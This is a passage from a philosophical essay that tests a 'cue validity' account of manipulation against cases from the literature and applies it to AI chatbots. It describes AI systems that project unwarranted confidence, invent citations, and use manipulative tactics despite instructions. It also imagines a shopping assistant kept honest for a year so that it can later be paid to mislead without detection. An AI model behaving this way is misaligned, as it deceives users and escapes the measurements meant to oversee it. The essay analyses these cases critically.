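Guilt trips are slightly more promising for the account, because feeling guilty is normally a sign of wrongdoing. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. If he is exaggerating, he has arguably produced the feeling without the wrongdoing it normally indicates. But in the example he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, and the parents may really be frightened.

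A case from Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* leaves even less room for a misleading cue. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his purpose. She relapses and he gets the job. He has manipulated her by exploiting her craving, even though she knew what he was doing all along.

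People can also manipulate others with true statements. Gorin imagines a researcher who needs dying patients for a drug trial. He tells them truthfully that the new drug has worse side effects than the standard one but lets people live twice as long, and doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. The account fits this case better than one might expect, because people take what a doctor chooses to mention as a sign of what matters, so his selection of facts is the misleading cue.

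A genuine title raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a licensed surgeon recommends a needless operation because he wants the fee. He has the training that his title indicates. The proposal could still cover this case, because his patient also takes the title as a sign that he is acting in her interest, which he isn't. That explanation doesn't work for an example the encyclopedia takes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced that it is the best treatment. The drug may be exactly right, and the doctor really would be upset. His authority works by putting pressure on the patient, so it doesn't matter whether it is good evidence.

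In the hardest of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will believe the lie. Gorin thinks this person is manipulating you throughout, although everything he says before the lie deserves your trust. A company could do the same with a shopping assistant by keeping it completely honest for a year and then letting advertisers pay for its recommendations. Anyone who measured the validity of the assistant's cues during that year would find nothing wrong.

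### Deception or manipulation

The cases that the proposal does cover may really be cases of deception, but Cohen (2017) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that one can intentionally give people false beliefs without deceiving them. Someone selling a house makes it smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. The seller has said nothing false and hidden no defects, and whoever buys the house is free to keep it smelling of pine. In Cohen's other example, a drug company colours its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and they wrongly conclude that its pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones.

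Cohen explains that deception gives a person's judgment the wrong data, whereas this kind of manipulation interferes with how the judgment works. By that standard, a forged diploma is deception, and Levy's comparison of bad defaults to lies suggests that other counterfeit cues are too. The pine scent probably falls outside the cue validity account, since there is little reason to think that houses smelling of pine were ever worth more. In these examples, the proposal would then pick out the deception rather than the manipulation.

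This objection is weaker than it looks, because Cohen prefers to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, so the forger can be guilty of both. His distinction is still useful for sorting the cues AI systems give. He counts a gesture or a silence as expressing a claim if people conventionally understand it that way. A confident tone probably expresses the claim "I'm sure", which can be false. Smooth sentences and clear type express no such claim, so if they make a statement seem truer, they do so in the same way as the pine.

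### A fabricated citation for a true claim

A chatbot might make a correct claim about a medicine but support it with a journal article that doesn't exist. The reader would end up with a true belief. Klenk considers a similar case, a version of *Othello* in which the wife really has been unfaithful. Klenk thinks Othello could still rightly complain that he had come to the truth in a bad way.

The cue validity account could ask whether a cue adds to people's miscalibration. This test does not count a chatbot that is always confident and nearly always right as manipulative, but it has trouble with fabricated citations. Suppose that 95 per cent of the claims with fabricated citations are true, and that the citations raise readers' confidence in those claims from 75 to 90 per cent. Readers were 20 points too doubtful and are now only 5 points too doubtful, so the fabricated citations have improved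 their calibration and the test does not count them as manipulative.

A better test would be based on what the cue indicates most directly. A citation indicates that a source exists and supports the claim. Readers may be 90 per cent sure of this when the chance is zero, so the fabricated citation misleads them badly about the source even as it improves their opinion of the claim. A confident tone indicates that the speaker has little doubt, so the reliable chatbot passes the test as long as its internal confidence is also high. The test also explains why the reader can complain. She can't check the claim by following the reference, and if she repeats the reference in her own work, she will have to explain it.

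### Which environment is normal

The account compares a cue's normal validity with its validity in the case at hand, so it needs two environments. A single statement belongs to many groups with different rates of accuracy, and anyone applying the account has to say which group matters and why. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

The normal environment could be the one in which the person learned to trust the cue. This works for a sixty-year-old who learned from letters and books that good prose takes knowledge. But a child who has learned to read mainly from chatbots may never have encountered fluent writing that was a sign of knowledge. On this view, AI prose could manipulate the sixty-year-old but not the child. That can't be right, because it implies that a company wouldn't be manipulating people if it reached them early enough.

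Taking the present environment as normal has a similar result. The more someone pollutes the environment, the less of what they do counts as manipulation. In the earlier example of human and AI advisers, the validity of a confident tone was 0.23 in an equal mixture, but it would be about 0.07 if nine-tenths of the statements came from the AI. A listener who believed every confident statement would then accept 35 falsehoods in every 100 statements she heard, up from 24 in the equal mixture. Yet the AI would no longer count as manipulating her, because confidence would no longer be normally reliable.

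It seems better to choose the environment that explains why people use the cue. Levy defines a reasoning mechanism by its function, which stays the same when conditions change. If the child trusts fluent writing partly because her parents and teachers do, and they trust it because writing well used to take knowledge, then the account implies the same verdict for her as for her grandfather. It also gives a reason to exclude cues that people trust for some other purpose. Perhaps people warm to friendly strangers because friendliness helps people cooperate, in which case friendliness never had the function of tracking accuracy.

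The explanation for people's trust in a cue can change. In fifty years, people may trust smooth writing because they have never seen any other kind, and the fact that it once took human effort may explain very little of their trust. Several explanations may also hold at once, with no way to decide how much each contributes. Researchers can still use human writers to estimate how valid the cue used to be, but they can't tell from the estimate alone that this is the environment that counts.

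The proposal also needs to specify which environment counts as "here". In one of Gorin's examples, David and his friend Jack both like Susan, who David knows is Catholic. Jack prefers to date Catholics, so David mentions that he saw her going into a synagogue. She was there to plan a charity event. Most people seen entering synagogues are probably Jewish, so the cue is reliable across the town. It is misleading among the remarks David makes to put off a rival, and that group is the relevant one because he chose the remark because it would mislead.

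The relevant environment for judging an influence, then, seems to be the output of the process that put the cue in front of the person. For David that process is his scheming, and for a chatbot it is the trained model. On this view, the programmer who wrote his own job proposal while his rivals had theirs generated did not manipulate the employer, because his proposal came from reading the job description. The employer can't tell the proposals apart, so she has to judge his by all the ones she receives. The environment that determines what she should believe is therefore different from the one that determines whether he manipulated her.

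### Once everyone knows

If everyone knew that AI prose is always fluent and gave its fluency no weight, the fluency would have no influence to object to. But people can know that a cue is uninformative and still respond to it. Klenk describes a marketing expert who doesn't plan to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they are targeted and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisements manipulate her despite her knowledge. Her case is invented, but the witnesses who denied that an officer's praise had affected them were affected as much as the others.

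It also matters whether people know what others know. Klenk takes an example from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville about Japanese propaganda in the Second World War, which promised good treatment to African American soldiers who deserted. The black soldiers knew the promise was a lie, but the propagandists were counting on white soldiers not to know that the black soldiers knew. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the black units. Similarly, an editor who gives no weight to polish in AI prose might still choose the more polished of two articles because she expects it to impress her readers.

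Klenk uses such cases against the view that manipulation is always hidden. On that view, influence is not manipulation if the victim notices it. Klenk objects that whether someone has manipulated a victim would then depend on the victim's alertness or luck, and that the view suggests victims who could have noticed are partly to blame. The cue validity account is open to the same objection because it requires the cue to have changed the person's mind. Its defenders can answer by distinguishing attempted from successful manipulation, so that a forger whose diploma fools nobody has still tried to manipulate people.

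His practical worry is harder to answer. If manipulation ends when people see through it, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain those responsible. Likewise, a company could tell its users to ignore the chatbot's tone instead of changing it.

### Conditions on the influencer

Several philosophers define manipulation partly by the influencer's state of mind, which would help with the sincere witness. Gorin, as quoted in the encyclopedia, says that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". An honest persuader who realises that her argument is unsound will stop, even if you haven't noticed the mistake, while a manipulator will carry on because the argument still persuades you. The witness would presumably withdraw her identification if she learned that it was wrong, so she is not a manipulator. The drug researcher is one, because he chose his wording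 for its effect.

Gorin's view also fits the case of someone who fabricates a citation to convince people of a truth. In what he calls paternalistic manipulation, the manipulator wants people to do what they have good reason to do, but chooses a method only because it works. In his example, a son can't persuade his mother, who has dementia, to have an infection treated. She sometimes mistakes him for her dead husband, so he pretends to be her husband and tells her to go to hospital. Gorin thinks this is manipulation, though he doesn't think all manipulation is wrong.

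Researchers can apply a version of Gorin's test to an AI system without deciding whether it has intentions. They could show the system that a premise in its most persuasive argument is false, then see whether it keeps using the premise with people who don't know it's false. A chatbot that sounds just as certain when its internal confidence is low fails in a similar way. But because the proposal requires the cue to be used deliberately, it excludes a system that can't act deliberately and a developer who never noticed the problem. It does cover a developer who learns that the tone misleads users and keeps it because users like it.

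The encyclopedia's main objection to such views is that it is unclear which of the many kinds of reasons manipulation fails to track. For example, a chatbot that comforts a grieving man with a kind falsehood may track his practical reasons but not his reasons for belief.

Klenk replaces deliberate failure with carelessness. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method reveals any reasons she may have to do so. Klenk later compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The definition covers the nagging teenager, who would use whatever method got him the phone, but not the witness, who wants the jurors to know what she saw.

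Klenk applies his definition to technology by asking whether designers would still have chosen a feature if it had not revealed reasons to users. His example is a meditation app that sends reminders to be mindful. He writes that the reminders are manipulative if the designers would not have chosen them in that case. This must be a slip, because on his own definition the careless designers are those who would have chosen them anyway. An AI company could ask the same question about confident wording. If it would have kept the wording even when the wording had not helped users tell which answers were right, perhaps because users rated it highly, the company was careless.

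The definition works less well when applied to the AI system itself. In 2021 Klenk argued that most intelligent machines couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons, so it was doubtful that they could aim to reveal reasons to anyone. Language models now write out reasons at length, so the argument at least needs updating. The argument would also count the accurate chatbot as manipulative, along with the misleading one. And a machine that is too simple to aim at revealing reasons presumably can't aim at changing people's minds either, which the definition also requires.

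According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires aiming to get someone to do what one wants and being reckless about how one does it. The manipulator need not be aware of having this aim. Recklessness usually means taking a risk one knows about. On that reading, Baron's condition applies to a developer who has seen evidence that the tone misleads people and releases the model anyway, but not to one who has never looked for such evidence. This gives companies a reason not to look. Klenk's condition covers both developers, since one who never asks whether the tone misleads people is clearly disregarding the answer.

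The philosopher Kate Manne goes further than Baron. She describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can act manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Something like this is possible with AI systems. Google DeepMind's model still used some tactics the researchers classed as manipulative, even when they had told it not to deceive. So a developer can't show that a system doesn't manipulate people just by pointing to its instructions.

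Robert Noggle's recent account looks at the effect on the victim. According to the encyclopedia, which Noggle wrote, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. In pressure, it is akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. Trusting an empty cue is a mistake of the first kind, so the cue validity proposal could be a special case of Noggle's account, with the rest of the account covering nagging and emotional blackmail. But a parent whose teenager nags her into buying a phone may be acting on her better judgment, if she decides that an evening's peace is worth the price.

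If inducing a mistake were enough for manipulation, the sincere witness and a chatbot without intentions would both be manipulators. In 1996, Noggle instead defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. This definition excludes the witness, but it also excludes a developer who only wanted high ratings.

The encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever make people buy more or stay longer. It may come to influence people in ways that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that it manipulates people only in a loose sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". Another suggestion is that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent such influence. This usefully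 identifies somebody who can change the system, but it is less helpful when the designer was careful, because users may still be misled.

### Using reason, and doing without a definition

Massimo Renzo gives the original reply to the bypassing account its strongest philosophical support. As the encyclopedia presents his view, a manipulator uses a person's capacity to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it, so that her own reasoning leads her to fall short of what she has reason to do. An example that Gorin quotes from Carol Rovane illustrates this. Someone wants you to take your umbrella and knows that you always do so when your housemates take theirs. He removes their umbrellas from the stand by the door. You notice, conclude that your housemates have taken them, and take yours. The trick works only on someone who reasons about why the umbrellas are missing.

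Renzo believes manipulation is wrong because it makes the victim's ability to decide for herself a means to somebody else's end. Even a manipulator who wants only what is good for her is imposing that end on her. Unlike cue validity, this explains why a person might resent a trick that left her better informed. But Renzo's account also requires that the manipulator exploit her reasoning intentionally. Like the victims in that account, the students who checked AI-written programs were let down by their own sensible method, but nobody was exploiting it to mislead them.

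Cohen now doubts that any definition can work. In a 2025 book that the encyclopedia summarises, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble clear examples more or less closely and no set of features is both necessary and sufficient. The features include an intention to operate the person like a mechanism, the use of psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and a departure from what one would expect in the situation. A forged diploma has most of them. A chatbot's unwarranted confidence has several but may lack the intention, so for Cohen it would be a less clear case, with no further fact about whether it is manipulation.

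If Cohen is right, the nagging teenager shows that the cue validity proposal describes only part of the cluster, rather than refuting it. Barnhill argues that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right not to be manipulated, thinks an approximate definition is good enough if it picks out what governments should regulate. An empty cue suits both purposes well because one can describe it exactly and, with some effort, measure it.

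### Definition, sufficient condition or warning sign

The proposal doesn't work as a definition because open temptation, nagging and a doctor's displeasure can all be manipulative without any misleading cue. Broadening "cue" to include them would make the word useless.

The original proposal also fails as a sufficient condition, because a sincere witness can meet it without manipulating anyone. It becomes much more plausible if we add Klenk's requirement that the influencer aims to change someone's mind and disregards whether the cue is informative to her, and also require that the cue mislead her about what it directly indicates, judged by the process that produced it. Klenk's requirement excludes people who mislead others in good faith. But as Klenk acknowledges, carelessness alone would make much ordinary buying and selling manipulative. Requiring a misleading cue limits manipulation to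 cases where the carelessness leaves someone with a false impression. This version would still be hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely find out what a company disregarded.

The proposal is most useful as a warning sign. By studying answers and readers, researchers can find a cue that people still trust although it no longer tracks the truth, without reading a company's emails or settling whether a model has aims. They will miss the shopping assistant that is honest only until its advertisers arrive. They will also sometimes flag people who have done nothing wrong, but those false alarms are still useful, because a sincere witness can mislead a jury into convicting an innocent man. Once a measurement is published, a developer that may truthfully have had no idea its chatbot's tone was misleading people will need another reason to leave the tone unchanged.
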